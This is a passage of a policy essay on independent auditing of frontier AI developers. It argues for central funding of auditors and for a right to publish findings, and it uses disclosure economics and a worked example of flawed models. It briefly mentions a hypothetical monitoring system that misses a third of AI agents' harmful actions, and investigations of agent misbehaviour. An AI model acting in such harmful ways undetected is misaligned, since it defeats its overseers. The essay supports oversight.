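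This would remove some of the largest weaknesses of the September laws. Developers could no longer avoid an audit or keep an unfavourable report from the state. Regulators would see what a company wanted to cut, as they do under the Digital Services Act. But the legislature would still have to decide how much of the findings the public should see.

The proposals have no legal force yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power. His statement did not mention compulsory audits. Those may be harder to pass, since lawmakers removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents.

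### Who should pay the auditors

The same experts suggested that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers would no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". METR takes no company fees, so central payment would not relieve that pressure on it. Assignment by the state could, if developers also had to give access to whichever auditor the state sent.

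Gujarat's experiment with factory auditors supports the idea, since random assignment and central payment were among the changes that led to more truthful reports. California would have trouble assigning auditors at random. Gujarat had many firms able to measure chimney smoke, but few organisations can assess a frontier AI model, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. Officials might have only two or three suitable candidates for a given job.

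The experts also proposed a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service that would give researchers more access to computing power, and would not fund audits.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund to pay the auditors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, which they compared with what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an auditor and rotate auditors between companies. Auditors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

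They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund with the first contributions. This would be quick, but a company could stop paying if it disliked a report. Government could make the payments compulsory, which would also make the fund less vulnerable to a bad year for donations. But evaluators would then depend on politicians, whose support can weaken quickly, as the troubles of the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, show.

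Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee for their own supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the first bills, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled them because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set its method of calculation. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct this. Platforms that make a loss pay nothing, however many users they have, so a loss-making AI developer could also pay nothing if its fee were calculated the same way.

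Basing the fund on capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie do, avoids that problem. But some leading AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which pay for the data centres, so the fund would have to count rented computing too.

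## Does evaluation need a right to publish?

Paying auditors from a common fund would probably make their reports more truthful, but an honest report is of little use if it reaches nobody who can act on it. A publication right would let an evaluator make its conclusions public without the developer's approval. The case for one has three steps:

1. An evaluation changes what a company does only if somebody who can act on the result learns of it.
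2. A company that controls the release of results can hold back the bad ones.
3. Outsiders then can't infer much from the absence of a report, because it might mean a bad result or no test at all.

If all three hold, and only public pressure would move the company, testing without a publication right does little for the public.

The first step of the argument is almost self-evident, but it doesn't establish who needs to learn the result. Factories in Gujarat cut their emissions once a regulator received honest readings, while the face-analysis companies in *Actionable Auditing* improved their software after researchers published its error rates. Often the developer itself can act, and it has its own reasons to fix a flaw that would annoy customers. The argument matters most when the developer's interests and the public's diverge, for instance when a fix would delay a launch by two months.

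Publication can be useful even when a developer cooperates. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, partly because of its own later tests, but found that the report itself did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In May, METR published its review of the original report alongside an updated review, which covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

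A private letter might have led to the same corrections, but readers would have seen only the corrected report, with no sign that the first version contained a counting error and a weak argument.

The second step holds even if nobody plans to mislead readers, because a communications team that trims one awkward sentence from each draft can still change what they conclude. Brundage and colleagues list "whether negative findings were softened or withheld" among the things that outsiders can't establish from public information. The third step is less obvious, because a well-known result in economics seems to contradict it.

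### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that under certain conditions companies end up disclosing everything, including bad news. *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), works through an example. A manager wants to sell a company for as much as possible. The company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the manager knows it. The manager may stay silent but may not lie.

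If every manager stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value, 1/2. Managers whose companies were worth more than 1/2 would therefore reveal their value. Buyers would work out that the remaining companies were worth between 0 and 1/2, and would pay only 1/4 for them. Managers of companies worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would then disclose too, and the price of a silent company would fall to 1/8. This would continue until everyone had disclosed, a process economists call unravelling.

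Algebra gives the same answer. Let P be the price that buyers pay for a silent company. Every manager whose company is worth more than P discloses, so the silent companies are worth between 0 and P, or P/2 on average. Buyers pay that average, so P must equal P/2, which means P is zero.

If this result held for AI, nobody would need a right to publish, because developers whose models passed a test would say so, and customers would take silence to mean that a model had failed. According to Jiang, though, the result assumes both that disclosure costs nothing and that the manager always has the information and the market knows it.

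### Hiding among the untested

Companies often keep quiet about things they could prove. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has anything to disclose. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) describe the models that followed, in which a company may or may not have observed a piece of private information.

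Suppose that in Jiang's example only 60 per cent of managers know what their company is worth, and that buyers know this percentage but not which managers are informed. The price of a silent company is then about 0.39 instead of zero. The silent companies include the 40 per cent whose managers don't know their value, which are worth 0.5 on average, and those whose managers know they are worth less than 0.39. A manager who knows that the company is worth 0.1 keeps quiet and sells it for almost four times its value. If 99 per cent of managers were informed, the price of a silent company would drop to about 0.09.

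AI developers are in much the same position as Dye's managers. Customers seldom know which models outsiders have tested, because confidentiality agreements can cover the existence of an evaluation as well as its results. A developer that withholds a bad result can therefore look like one whose model was never tested.

Companies have other reasons to stay silent. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose selectively, and the obvious case is information that would help a rival. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds that a company may not know what its audience wants to hear. This fits AI well, because a test showing that a model is very good at hacking may impress investors and alarm regulators. If developers sometimes have innocent reasons for silence, outsiders can't treat silence as an admission.

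Readers may not be suspicious enough of silence either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could reveal a fact to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld facts unless they received repeated feedback. People who use AI products seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them later which silent developers had bad test results.

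### One thousand models

An example with figures invented for easy arithmetic shows how much the public loses. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 models have a serious flaw. Evaluators test 600 of the 1,000, chosen without regard to quality, so 180 of the tested models are flawed and 420 are sound. Their tests catch 80 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the sound ones. The evaluators therefore write 186 adverse reports, of which 144 are right and 42 are wrong. They also write 414 clean reports, 36 of them on flawed models.

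| What the developer may do | What the public sees | Models | Flawed models | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because evaluators publish every result | Adverse report | 186 | 144 | 77% |
| | Clean report | 414 | 36 | 9% |
| | No test | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Block adverse reports and hide the tests | Clean report | 414 | 36 | 9% |
| | Silence | 586 | 264 | 45% |
| Block adverse reports but not hide the tests | Test announced, no report | 186 | 144 | 77% |
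| | Clean report | 414 | 36 | 9% |
| | No test | 400 | 120 | 30% |

When developers can block adverse reports and hide the tests, a careful reader who sees nothing about a model should put the chance of a flaw at 45 per cent, because the models with no published report include 264 flawed ones and 322 sound ones. That is higher than the 30 per cent for all models but much lower than the 77 per cent that an adverse report would have justified. A reader who isn't sceptical will assume 30 per cent and underestimate the danger.

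Suspicion also falls on developers that were never invited to take part in a test. An untested model has a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, but a careful reader has to treat the chance as 45 per cent because other developers suppressed their results.

Silence becomes more informative as testing becomes more common. If evaluators tested only 100 of the 1,000 models, a model with no published result would have a 32 per cent chance of a flaw, almost the same as if readers knew nothing about it. If evaluators tested all 1,000 and everyone knew it, the chance would be 77 per cent, and unravelling would work much as Grossman and Milgrom described. A law that requires every leading developer to be audited therefore makes it harder to hide a bad result, even without requiring publication.

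A right to announce that a test has started and ended provides much of the benefit of a right to publish, as the last three rows of the table show. The developer can still block the report, but a reader who knows that a test took place and no report followed can put the chance of a flaw at 77 per cent, so few developers would gain much from blocking reports.

In practice the inference would be weaker, because tests also end for innocent reasons such as a cancelled product or a shortage of staff. If one in ten of the tests that would have found no flaw ended early, a model whose test produced no report would have a 65 per cent chance of a flaw. The example also assumes that evaluators choose models without regard to quality. Developers that expect bad results may avoid testing, in which case more than 30 per cent of untested models would have a flaw.

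Notice alone does not reveal what the evaluators found. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether the flaw concerns drug doses or computer hacking, and the figure would be 77 per cent in either case. The developers of the 42 sound models also can't easily clear their names while nobody else can examine the evidence.

Once the findings are public, another evaluator can repeat the test. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a second adverse result raises the chance of a flaw from 77 to 96 per cent, and a clean one lowers it to 43 per cent. Evaluators often use similar methods and will sometimes repeat each other's mistakes, so a second test would usually change the estimate by less than this.

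### What the right would contain

Suppose an evaluator working inside a developer tests the system that monitors the company's AI agents and finds that it misses a third of their harmful actions. What should the evaluator be free to publish, and when?

Evaluators don't need to publish everything. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of disclosure: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, covering findings, supporting evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish the summary if the auditor attests that it is fair.

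A right to publish conclusions is narrower than a right to publish a detailed report, but it would be enough to fix the main problem in the worked example. The evaluator could state that the monitoring system missed about a third of the harmful actions in testing, and call this inadequate, without describing the actions it missed. The evaluator should write this text itself, because a company can draft a summary in which every sentence is fair but the worst finding appears in the last paragraph.

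The developer should be able to remove material only on grounds listed in advance, which could include security weaknesses, technical secrets that a rival could use, personal data and instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. The list needs careful drafting. Dye counts information as proprietary if disclosing it could change a company's future earnings. That definition suits a theory of markets, but in a contract it would cover every unfavourable safety finding, since any of them might drive customers away.

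Charnock and colleagues want developers to have only a narrow right of redaction. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so a developer couldn't remove a finding just because it looks bad. The two sides will still disagree about some passages, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration. A dispute over one paragraph shouldn't delay the rest of the report. The evaluator could publish on time, mark the gap, and add the paragraph later if the arbitrator allows it.

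Without a deadline, a company can block a report by never finishing its review. METR gave four companies a week to review the draft of its Frontier Risk Report, after they had agreed which information it could use. The EU's code of practice normally caps delays to publication at 30 business days for research on models already on sale. The EU limit seems reasonable for a report that the company is seeing for the first time. If the company hasn't answered by then, the evaluator should be free to publish. An unrepaired weakness may justify delaying the details for longer, but someone other than the developer should approve that delay.

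Readers also need to know what is missing. Like the Frontier Risk Report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face breach, opens with a statement that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions. The agreements that Apollo and Transluce signed in November also let them explain how redactions affected their findings. These notices would be even more useful if they gave the reason for each redaction, because "security" and "trade secret" suggest different things about what the company removed.

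The same applies to evaluations that end early. An evaluator could publicly register each evaluation at the start, as medical researchers register trials, and announce when it ends. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public website, run by an oversight body, that would show each developer's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. That site would be a natural place for these entries. If a developer withdrew, both sides could state why, much as a listed American company and its former auditor must when they part. A developer with an innocent reason could then avoid the suspicion that comes with silence.

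These terms will not last if evaluators can waive them. An evaluator that wants early access to a new model has little bargaining power, and a developer can offer the work to someone less demanding. A law could void any clause that waives the right to publish, as Congress voided standard terms that forbid customers to review a product. Until then, evaluators could agree on a common contract and refuse to work without it, but this works only if none of them accepts other terms.

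### Keeping access after a bad report

Retaliation is probably the hardest part to prevent. A developer can punish an evaluator for a harsh report without suing, by not inviting the evaluator back. Nobody outside would know, and the developer could truthfully say that it has no obligation to work with anyone in particular.

Guaranteed access for several years would remove much of that threat. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that participants in joint tests should be able to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build. Kenya was credited as a co-author of a joint government test of AI agents, but the public record showed no right to rerun the test or reuse its materials. Without that right, a co-author can't easily check a shared text before approving or rejecting it.

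A law could also require developers to give an independent body written reasons if they end an evaluator's access within, say, a year of a critical report. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose that evaluators should get whatever access they ask for during an assessment unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Developers could still invent reasons, but they would have to put them on record.

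Lawsuits are another form of pressure. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and might fear being sued by a company whose share price fell after an honest report. They expect some auditors to avoid the riskiest systems for this reason. They would protect auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable when people get hurt. A patient harmed by a carelessly issued certificate, like the women with PIP implants, should still be able to sue.

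### What evaluators would owe in return

Anyone allowed to publish damaging findings about a company without its consent should also accept duties, starting with disclosing conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the developer and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want auditors to avoid relying on a single client for much of their income. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees coming from one client, but they doubt this would work in an industry with so few developers to audit.

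Evaluators should also explain what they did. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute asks them to state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents. A test that imitates an ordinary customer can't show what an expert criminal could achieve with the same model, and a reader who doesn't know which user the test represents may draw the wrong conclusion.

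An evaluation's limits should be as prominent as its findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, not to a developer or product brand as a whole. This rule protects developers from unfair generalisations and the public from outdated reassurance.

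Evaluators will make mistakes, so they need a routine for correcting them. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a good model, because METR left the original review in place, published the updated one beside it, and promised another if Anthropic's changes affected its opinion. Brundage and colleagues also suggest recording the developer's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final report. They would have lead auditors sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

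Evaluators have to hold back dangerous material even when no contract requires it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would withhold details about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, computer attacks and ways round a model's safeguards. Evaluators also have reason to withhold test questions, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will then be too high.

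### Would developers simply refuse?

Opponents of a publication right can argue that it would leave the public knowing less. Most evaluations of unreleased models are voluntary, and a developer that can't stop an embarrassing report may refuse the test. METR offered companies the option to withdraw quietly, partly to keep them involved.

The harm done by refusal depends on what testing achieves in private. In the worked example, evaluators found 144 real flaws and told the developers about all of them. If a publication right halved the number of tests, evaluators would find only 72, and publication would have to make developers twice as likely to repair a flaw to produce the same number of repairs. An advantage of publication is that the public would learn which 93 models had received adverse reports and could avoid them. But if developers already repair most of what evaluators find in private,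 a right that halved the number of tests would probably do more harm than good.

Nobody has measured how many developers would refuse to work with evaluators who had a right to publish, but the available evidence suggests fewer than pessimists fear. Four of the largest developers accepted a report from METR that they had no right to approve, although they could redact it or withdraw without the public knowing. OpenAI later let Apollo and Transluce discuss its redactions publicly. These companies wanted credit for openness, and their customers and governments were watching. A smaller developer with less to gain might well have refused.

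A law can require companies to accept testing. In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*, requires large developers of the most capable models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act in Congress would require an assessment every six months. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Companies in those industries can't keep operating if they refuse to let inspectors in. Where testing is compulsory, a right to publish can't reduce the number of tests, so the case for that right is much stronger.

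This suggests introducing the right in stages. While testing is voluntary, evaluators might insist on public notice whenever a test takes place, a report is redacted or an evaluator withdraws, which would be a small burden on an honest developer. They might also negotiate to publish as much of their findings as possible. Legislators who make testing compulsory could require publication of the conclusions as well.

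### Secrets and dangerous details

Developers worry that evaluators will reveal their secrets. This worry is mostly about giving evaluators access rather than letting them publish, because an evaluator who never publishes can still leak a secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and imposing a waiting period before they join a rival developer.

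Evaluators do make security mistakes. METR (2026) noticed a jump in model usage, found that one of its keys for using public AI models had been stolen, and traced the theft to a researcher's personal computing instance. It revoked the researcher's access, wiped the laptop and told the AI company concerned, then clarified its rules about putting METR's credentials or data on outside machines. A security consultant confirmed that the attackers had taken nothing else. The incident is a reason for evaluators to keep developers' data off their own machines, as OpenAI's on-site arrangements already require, but it has little bearing on whether evaluators should publish their conclusions.

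An evaluator's conclusion can itself be commercially sensitive. A report that an unreleased model is the best in the world at writing software would reveal to competitors what the company was about to release. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars publication of results about unreleased models. A delay would be better than a ban. The evaluator could publish after the model's release or after a fixed number of months, whichever came first, so that a company could not suppress a result by keeping the model for its own use. Findings about safeguards could appear sooner, since they reveal little about a model's abilities.

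Dangerous information is a more serious concern, because even a bare conclusion can help an attacker. If an evaluator announces that a chatbot on sale gives useful advice on growing a virus, a few readers will go and ask it, and they may not need the evaluator's questions to find the weakness. The evaluator should report such findings first to the developer and a competent government body, and delay the public version until the developer has fixed the problem or taken the model off sale. The government body should set the waiting time, because the developer has a reason to ask for a longer one.

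### When the evaluator is wrong

Evaluators will publish some false alarms. In the worked example, nearly one in four adverse reports (42 of 186) is wrong, although the tests are fairly accurate. A small developer might lose its main customer over a false one. Headlines tend to omit error rates, and a later correction reaches fewer people than the original report.

This is a good argument for a right of reply. The developer should see the draft, point out factual errors and have its response published in the same document. It is a weaker argument for a veto. A developer will object to true findings as well as false ones, so its objection doesn't show readers whether a finding is true. Nancy Olivieri's warnings about the drug deferiprone remained in dispute for years, but other doctors could examine them because they were published.

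Blocking reports also protects sound developers less than it seems to. When companies can hide adverse reports, a careful reader gives every model without a published report a 45 per cent chance of a flaw, including the 280 sound ones that nobody tested. When reports are published, suspicion falls mainly on 186 models, and a second test can clear most of the sound ones among them.

Another problem is delay. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full outside investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, since it may involve running the models again, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. By then customers have made their decisions and legislators may have turned to other issues. METR suggests narrower early investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner. An early report could state what happened and which systems it affected, and leave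 the cause for later, because investigators are most likely to go wrong when they try to explain quickly why a model misbehaved.

### Reports that only a regulator or a board reads

The public may not need to see evaluation results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats outside assessments as support for a company's own two-stage process, in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. On that view, the results are mainly for the developer. American auditors who discover an illegal act report it privately to the SEC under section 10A, and the threat of a report gives them leverage over management.

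Private reports have an advantage because the reader can see everything. A regulator with the full report on the monitoring system would learn exactly which harmful actions it missed, while the public would learn only that it missed a third of them. Brundage and colleagues would limit the full report to company leaders and some regulators. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough to give outsiders well-founded trust, because much of the relevant detail is confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

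But the private reader must be able and willing to act. A regulator needs the legal power to delay or withdraw a model, staff who understand the report, and enough political support to use that power against a large company. The European Commission has had the legal power since August 2026. As of December, California still lacked the power to order a shutdown. Even a capable regulator may be slow when dozens of reports arrive in the same month.

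Boards can act faster, because they can tell the chief executive to wait. Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved concerns to go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to government if that fails. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Publication is especially important because a board is part of the organisation that gains from the launch. Without these reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether the board had acted on a warning or had read it and approved the release anyway.

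An evaluator can also make both a private report and a public one. The board and the regulator could receive the full findings on the first day, and the evaluator could publish its conclusions 30 business days later with the developer's reply. The developer would have six weeks to repair the monitoring system and could announce the repair in its reply. A board that might ignore a confidential warning has more reason to act if it knows when the evaluator will publish.

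A right to publish would add much less where a regulator receives every report in full, can stop a release and has a record of doing so. Outsiders would still need some way to check that record, as Congress's audit office did with the SEC's section 10A reports. A regulator of AI developers could itself publish yearly figures on how many adverse reports it received, how many led to a repair or a delayed release, and how many it decided not to act on.
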